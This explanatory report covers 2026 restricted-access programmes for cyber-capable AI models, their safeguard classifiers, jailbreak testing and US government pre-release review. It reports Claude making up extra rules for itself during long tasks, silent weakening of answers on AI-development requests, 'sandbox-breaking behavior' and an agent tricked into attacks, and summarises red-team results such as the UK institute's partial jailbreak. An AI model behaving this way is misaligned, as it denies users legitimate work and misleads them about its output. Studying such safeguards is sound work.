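OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, along with patching tools. On 10 August the company split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had been complaining about leading models refusing their requests.

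The tiers correspond to two barriers. External safeguards screen requests, and the model is trained to refuse some tasks. Daybreak Blue removes the external screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for defensive work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less often and to perform better on some security tasks.

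OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the outside screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which this test did not measure.

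The two models were closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard step limit. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI ran all these tests itself. The results suggest that Daybreak Red mainly gives users a model that refuses fewer requests and is only sometimes more capable.

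OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. It said they had also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

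Accounts of the fixes conflict. According to The Indian Express, Mozilla had begun releasing fixes, and OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites the security news site CyberScoop as saying that the owners had patched all the flaws, and TechCrunch as saying that OpenAI had prepared patches for the 948 Linux issues. The Indian Express's more cautious account seems more likely, because a maintainer still has to accept a prepared patch.

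OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all approved Daybreak Red customers immediately and planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to them over the following weeks. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber*. That is two and a half times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Public and restricted versions

A company can sell a dangerous model widely if it blocks the dangerous abilities for most customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also rated Critical and on general sale. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI gave the newer model tighter safeguards, which OpenAI admits restrict some legitimate security testing. Professionals who need the blocked abilities must apply to Daybreak.

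This makes the safeguards on the public model part of the access rules, since a user who gets past them gains some, but not all, of what OpenAI reserves for approved customers. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

Business Today (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* that Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. TecAdmin dates the model's release to 13 October. Google then previewed Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, to cyber defenders in late October and made it generally available on 10 November. Defenders had Carbon for roughly two weeks before everyone else, which was too little time to make many of the repairs that Glasswing's results showed were needed.

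Like the June pair, Anthropic's two November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways to qualify for the restricted version, which has reduced safeguards: a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Approval in one field does not extend to the other, so a verified security team keeps the ordinary safeguards on biology. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 per million tokens.

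Some customers can benefit from a restricted model without being able to give it instructions. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access because the user cannot steer the model towards writing an attack. A detailed report of an unpatched flaw could still help an attacker who obtained it, so the results need careful handling.

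### How companies vet applicants and remove them

Anthropic's cyber programme has three levels, which it introduced in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

| Level | Main work covered | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
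| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they use basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

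Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a recent contract, report or client reference. The organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its testers use. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, and applicants must explain which tasks they cannot do at the level below.

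These checks establish who applicants are and what they have done, but not what they will do with the model. For some security controls, the only evidence is the organisation's own statement, so monitoring after approval matters a good deal. Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Customers already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for their internal work, which protects their secrets but leaves Anthropic with less data for investigations.

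Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At every level of access, it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and physical damage. A customer can also lose access for using the model to serve its own clients without separate approval. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the published rules describe no appeal for customers Anthropic has removed.

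OpenAI checks identity, monitors use and requires legal statements about the work. Since 1 September, individual accounts in Daybreak have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added further identity requirements and has the model check in with OpenAI more often during high-risk tasks.

Outsiders cannot judge how well the vetting works. Neither company's published terms give the number of applicants refused or customers removed. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but has not explained how it picked the first customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

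### Objections to selective access

Early access can give large companies an advantage over smaller competitors. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. SecurityWeek reports that Daybreak's partners include Accenture, IBM and KPMG. The main reply is that these companies' software is so widely used that fixing it protects everyone who depends on it. That argument is persuasive for a browser or an operating system, but weaker for a consultancy that can use the model to win clients, or for a bank's internal systems.

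Smaller defenders have to wait for access. In June, when its programme had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Willison, who was not among the partners, still considered the delay a reasonable trade for giving trusted teams extra time. But some researchers told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

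Companies have responded by widening access and offering funding. Individual open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, and ordinary users can look for flaws in their own code without verification. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August for organisations that help open-source projects, and OpenAI announced a $1 billion initiative for professionals who protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic's fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can speed up the search for flaws and the drafting of patches, but volunteers still have to find time to review the patches.

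Defenders outside the United States also have to worry that the US government could block their access. All eleven outside launch partners were American, and the countries reported for the June expansion were friendly to the United States. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must pass a review involving the US government. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the June suspension, it began with a set of US organisations. Anthropic says it plans to add more partners overseas, but it cannot guarantee foreign customers access if the US government objects.

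Every additional user also creates another opportunity for a leak. Suppose each organisation independently has a 0.5% chance each year of letting an attacker use its access. With n organisations, the chance of at least one such leak is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

That gives about 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. The 0.5% figure is an illustration, and real organisations differ, but the total risk can grow quickly even if each member is careful. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, a leak of this kind exposes a login, which the developer can shut off if it notices the leak. User limits and tools that return only results reduce the danger further. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who called OpenAI's two tiers "a good first step".

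The hardest objection to answer is that private companies are choosing whom to protect first. A hospital left out of the first group bears some of the risk from similar models but has no say in the decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that public bodies should decide who gets which level of access. It proposes three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A system's ability, autonomy, the field it serves, and its intended use and safety record would each indicate a tier, and the highest of these tiers would apply.

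Toh and Jain acknowledge that companies can assign tiers faster than regulators can, though without independent checks. They prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certify the assignments. Speed was important in April, when Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon and no such body was ready to choose the partners. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over this kind of security work. Six months later, Anthropic was still choosing most participants itself and had brought in the US government to help review the most sensitive applications.

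## Building safeguards for a general release

A developer cannot check the identity and intentions of everyone who might use a generally available model, so it has to control what the model will do. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combined classifiers that block risky requests as they arrive, training that makes the model refuse some tasks, monitoring of past conversations, and access controls. The classifiers were the main reason the company felt able to release the model in June 2026, two months after it had withheld a similar model from general release. The classifiers also blocked many harmless requests.

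### One model, two products

Because Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, Anthropic can make a new version by turning off the classifiers for one subject. Project Glasswing's partners received a version of Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cyber ones.

The classifiers make a large difference in cybersecurity. Anthropic's system card for the two models reports that Mythos 5 built a complete exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88%) on the Firefox exercise earlier used for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it does about as well as that model on cyber tasks. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. That conclusion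 depends entirely on the classifiers, because the stronger abilities are still in the weights.

Anthropic's written policies do not seem to have required these safeguards. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, has two tiers of cyber risk. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that still need human help to carry out a large operation, but added the classifiers anyway. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

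### How Fable 5 handles a request

Fable 5 checks for dangerous cyber requests in two stages. The first is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). The probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combines the results from both stages to decide whether to block the conversation. Most requests never reach the second stage, which presumably reduces the computation needed.

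Anthropic explains in the system card that the response to a block depends on the product. In the Claude website and apps, fallback is automatic and the user sees a notice naming the model that replied. The standard API has no fallback by default. The customer's program receives a refusal with a code for the category, and the customer can write its own fallback or switch on Anthropic's. If a business does neither, its software may stop partway through a task.

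The classifiers keep checking throughout a conversation. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, though nobody was trying to evade them. The delay suggests that an attack can take time to become recognisable. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers, also found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern once enough pieces of an attack had appeared together.

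To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble jailbreaks. It then added attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

### Where the classifiers draw the line

In July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

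| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
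| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, teaching | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

A classifier cannot reliably sort every request into these categories. A professional tester who has the system owner's permission can type the same words as a criminal who doesn't. What counts as the third example of high-risk use also changes as other models become as capable.

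Anthropic deals with this uncertainty partly through the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. It made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The larger margin reduces the number of harmful requests that the classifiers miss and acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from the narrow and universal kinds, which reach dangerous behaviour. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifiers should have blocked, but the request is usually inside the safety margin, such as one for help in finding a flaw that other models can find too.

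Companies and researchers can disagree about which type they are looking at. Within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. At the end of June, the company said all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. Developers have an interest in calling jailbreaks minor, which is one reason Anthropic and its partners have begun work on a shared scoring system.

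The biology classifiers were much broader. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Harmless and dangerous biology are hard to tell apart. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

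One test in the system card helps explain the caution. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the other three produced better plans than all the specialists, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of expertise. Six teams are too few to establish this, but Anthropic called the result the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching its threshold for novel weapons.

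Another set of classifiers screens for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a rival model. Distillation could spread Fable 5's abilities to models with no safeguards.

### Refusals, monitoring and data retention

Another layer of protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests. In tests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 gave a harmless answer to 97% of harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. But an attacker can try again after a refusal, and a model may comply if it misunderstands the situation. In August, hackers misled the coding agent Cursor about the nature of a break-in and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

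Monitoring after the fact can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as an attack spread over many requests. This requires stored data, so Anthropic announced at the launch that it would require 30-day retention for all traffic on Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. The company promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

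Mandatory retention was a drawback for businesses that handle confidential material and had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned buyers that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed the requirement among the few reasons not to use the model he considered obviously the best.

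Anthropic softened the rule in September. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring on it there. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers use the model with no data retention in the meantime. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* described 30-day retention as the default.

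None of these layers protects against theft of the weights. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt to steal them could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

### What the testing before launch found

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, however, the public bounty, which accounts for roughly 1,000 hours, used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Only participants in a smaller private competition attacked Fable 5 itself.

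| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful requests; sometimes several steps of a longer attack |
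| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five more on another | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated tester | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

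The UK AI Security Institute obtained the most worrying result. Within hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They then extended it to tasks in which the model acts by itself, but could not reliably get the model to complete long ones. The Institute was still modifying the method when Anthropic released Fable 5, and Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

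The Institute cautioned that these were interim results and that the time its staff took does not measure how strong the safeguards are compared with those of other models. But Anthropic places exploiting flaws in its high-risk category. The company's later statement that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor is hard to reconcile with this result, unless it meant only those reported after launch.

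Another unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful cyber requests, even when they used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The two results suggest that the classifiers are far better at stopping people who copy existing techniques than experts who develop new ones. That is still useful, because there are many more people who copy techniques.

The bounty's rules also made attacks harder than they would be in practice. Participants had no API access, so they could not heavily automate their attempts, nor could they rewind a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's automated tester could rewind, so its 5% figure is informative, but the tasks were mostly simple and Anthropic built both the test and the safeguards.

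Even a perfect record in the private competition leaves room for doubt. If each attempt had a 0.15% chance of success, 2,000 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time. An attacker with the same odds who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0015)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

But 1,000 attempts would also give Anthropic many chances to notice the attacker and close the account. The company aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and the tests roughly support this. Classifiers can therefore delay attackers, but a developer needs monitoring and quick repairs to make use of the delay.

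### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 198 malicious requests and 9,998 harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the equivalent figures for Fable 5.

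| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 999,800 |
| Blocked | 198 | 9,998 |
| Allowed | 2 | 989,802 |

Only 198 of the 10,196 blocks, about 2%, are correct. Catching 99.9% of malicious requests instead of 99% would add about two correct blocks. Cutting the error rate on harmless requests from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 wrong ones, but wrong blocks would still outnumber correct ones five to one.

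A two-stage check can produce the same totals with less computation. If the first stage flags 99.5% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones, it sends 199 malicious and 49,990 harmless requests to the second stage. The more compute-intensive classifier therefore examines only about 5% of the traffic. If it blocks 99.5% of the malicious requests it receives and a fifth of the harmless ones, the result is again 198 correct blocks and 9,998 wrong ones. The weakness of this design is that the second stage never checks malicious requests that the first stage misses.

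Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption but not the false-positive rate.

A session can also contain many requests. If each request has a chance q of being blocked, independently of the others, the share of sessions with at least one block is

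1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where n is the number of requests in a session. For 5% of sessions to contain a block, q would be about 1% with five requests per session, but only about 0.26% with twenty. Anthropic's launch figures do not include the average length of a session, so nobody can convert its 5% into a rate per request.

Blocks fall mostly on people who work in a few fields, so they are not independent. Someone who uses Fable 5 to draft contracts might never see one, while a biologist using it at launch would have seen them constantly. Thezvi described the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback as "sometimes comically" broad. An average across all users does not show how bad the service was for biologists.

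Fallback makes each mistaken block less disruptive, because a student with a harmless question about cells still gets an answer from a good model. It helps less when the work needs Fable 5's extra ability or when a business's software treats the block as an error.

### The hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling users, instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this in the first version of the system card, quoted in *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026). The possible methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic,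 from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models. The company argued that technical enforcement would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break the ban, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. One argument for secrecy is that people who do not know they have triggered a safeguard cannot easily learn to avoid it.

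Critics told Fortune (2026) that this broke the basic expectation that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a visible fallback can complain or use another model, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may trust it. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

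Anthropic soon gave way and removed the hidden limits. The system card's list of changes for 11 June records that these requests now trigger a fallback to an Opus model, as requests in the other restricted areas do. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) dates the removal to 10 June.

The episode was still affecting users' trust in November, when some complained that Claude seemed to be obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work, but admitted that hiding the June limits had been a mistake. He attributed part of the problem to excessive caution, saying that during a long task Claude can make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. His explanation may well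 be right, but users had reason to be suspicious because the company had secretly weakened answers on the same subject five months earlier.

### Later corrections

Anthropic's first change to the cyber classifiers was to add one in late June to address the bypass that prompted the government's order. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic improved the biology classifiers on 7 August. It rewrote the rules for what they should block, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifiers. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get help from Fable 5 with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so professional biologists could not rely on Fable 5 for research.

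With Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction came from newly allowing the model to search for software flaws, though not to build exploits for them, so the figure does not show how much better the classifiers had become at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. These figures include correct blocks, so the reduction in blocked legitimate requests may not be 55%. Most of the reduction probably comes from harmless requests, since malicious ones are likely to be rare. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which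 matters because a company can also reduce blocks by making its classifiers less strict.

Fable 5.2 sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 but still sends blocked cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, probably because Anthropic's newer Opus models are much better at hacking. Programmers' harmless requests are blocked less often than before, but each block means a larger drop in capability as Fable improves and the cyber fallback stays the same.

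## Government testing and approval before release

A developer that takes part in the US government's voluntary review gives federal officials access to a nearly finished model up to 30 days before outside partners receive it. The bodies that run the tests cannot forbid a release. But the Commerce Department can restrict a model through export controls, as it did in June 2026, so a developer has reason to take the government's requests seriously.

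### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The text in the Federal Register includes no test for other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

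The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to design the review framework, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model is covered, and then to provide access under terms covering confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The law firm Pillsbury noted reports that earlier drafts of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review.

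Under the order, the 30 days come before the planned release to "other trusted partners", although some news reports described them as a period before public release. If a developer started with a restricted release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the review would come before the partners had access. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government less time.

The order also told the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and decide which patches are most urgent. That could help with the backlog that Project Glasswing exposed, in which thousands of reported flaws had no known patch. But the order directs officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, while the shortage is mainly of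 people to fix them.

The order's section on AI models does not authorise mandatory licensing, so agencies cannot use it to require a licence. A later clause expressly preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials presented it to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. According to Axios' *Scoop* of 9 September 2026, those companies were largely relying on their memory of it.

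Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026, citing people briefed on the meetings, describes the framework. It covers closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights, if they have state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

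The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. This makes sense because testing an early version reveals little about the safeguards customers will encounter. But it also means that testers would find a serious problem only when the company is almost ready to launch and a delay is most disruptive.

The framework leaves out open models, even though a check before release matters most for them, since a developer cannot take back published weights. The exclusion does little harm while the most dangerous models are closed, but it will matter more if open models catch up.

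### What the testing institutes can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It measures dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and tries to get past safeguards. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Anthropic had already been working with US government testers for nearly two years.

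The data company Scale AI developed one of the tests, DualChem, with the center. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question's potential for harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

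The center has few resources for this work. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

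By then the administration was changing the center's role. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could change or suppress test results, while others hope closer contact with the president will bring it more money.

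The UK AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers and has no legal power to block a release. It tested GPT-5.6's cyber abilities, safeguards, alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) and how easily people can monitor the model, according to OpenAI's system card.

| Body | Role | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides whether a model is covered by the June order | No |
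| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Tests models and safeguards by agreement | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and safeguards by agreement | No |
| US Commerce Department | Oversees CAISI and issues export controls | It can restrict who receives a model |
| European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that a source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. On 24 June, two days before the preview, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

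OpenAI's own policy did not require it to keep Sol from the public. The company rated the model High for cybersecurity, below Critical. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. One of OpenAI's own stated reasons for releasing Sol in phases was that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model.

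About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Accounts of who chose them differ slightly:

- OpenAI's announcement says only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.
- Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback.
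- Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

Most likely, OpenAI drew up the list and officials could reject names on it. Neither side published criteria for accepting a customer. The government said it was concerned about the model's abilities, but that does not explain why only some companies could get access to the model.

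During the next two weeks, CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Altman did not specify the changes.

In June, OpenAI said that a larger model would review a conversation if a classifier flagged it as risky. In July, according to IT Brief UK, the company described a monitor that did not rely only on classifier flags. This may be one of the changes, or just a fuller description of the same system. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by human experts anyway, so it might have made some of the changes without the government's involvement. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review found a serious problem.

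### How voluntary the request was

The White House denied that it had approved the release. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. It had begun discussing the model with the administration before Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the order against Anthropic cannot have been the only reason it cooperated.

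But the timing put OpenAI under pressure. The Commerce Department had just used export controls to force a competitor's models off the market, and its head, Lutnick, was now asking about approval for Sol. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say he warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. Axios' account of the conversation is milder, and neither man seems to have published a record. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had good reason to think that refusing could do it more harm than a short delay.

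OpenAI also had something to gain from agreeing. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* points out that a company is harder to blame for a dangerous model if the government took part in the release. A company might want that protection even without a threat, so OpenAI's consent does not prove coercion.

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". That description fits the two June cases, taken together, better than it fits the executive order. A formal licensing process would at least let a company apply for a licence and challenge the decision.

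### Anthropic's four commitments

On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, the company made four commitments about future cooperation, some of which continued its existing work.

- Early access: Anthropic will let designated government partners test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Its own technical staff will work alongside the testers.
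- Sharing safeguard failures: when Anthropic learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate, tell the relevant officials and give them the repaired safeguards to test. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- Joint research: Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
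- A common industry standard: Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

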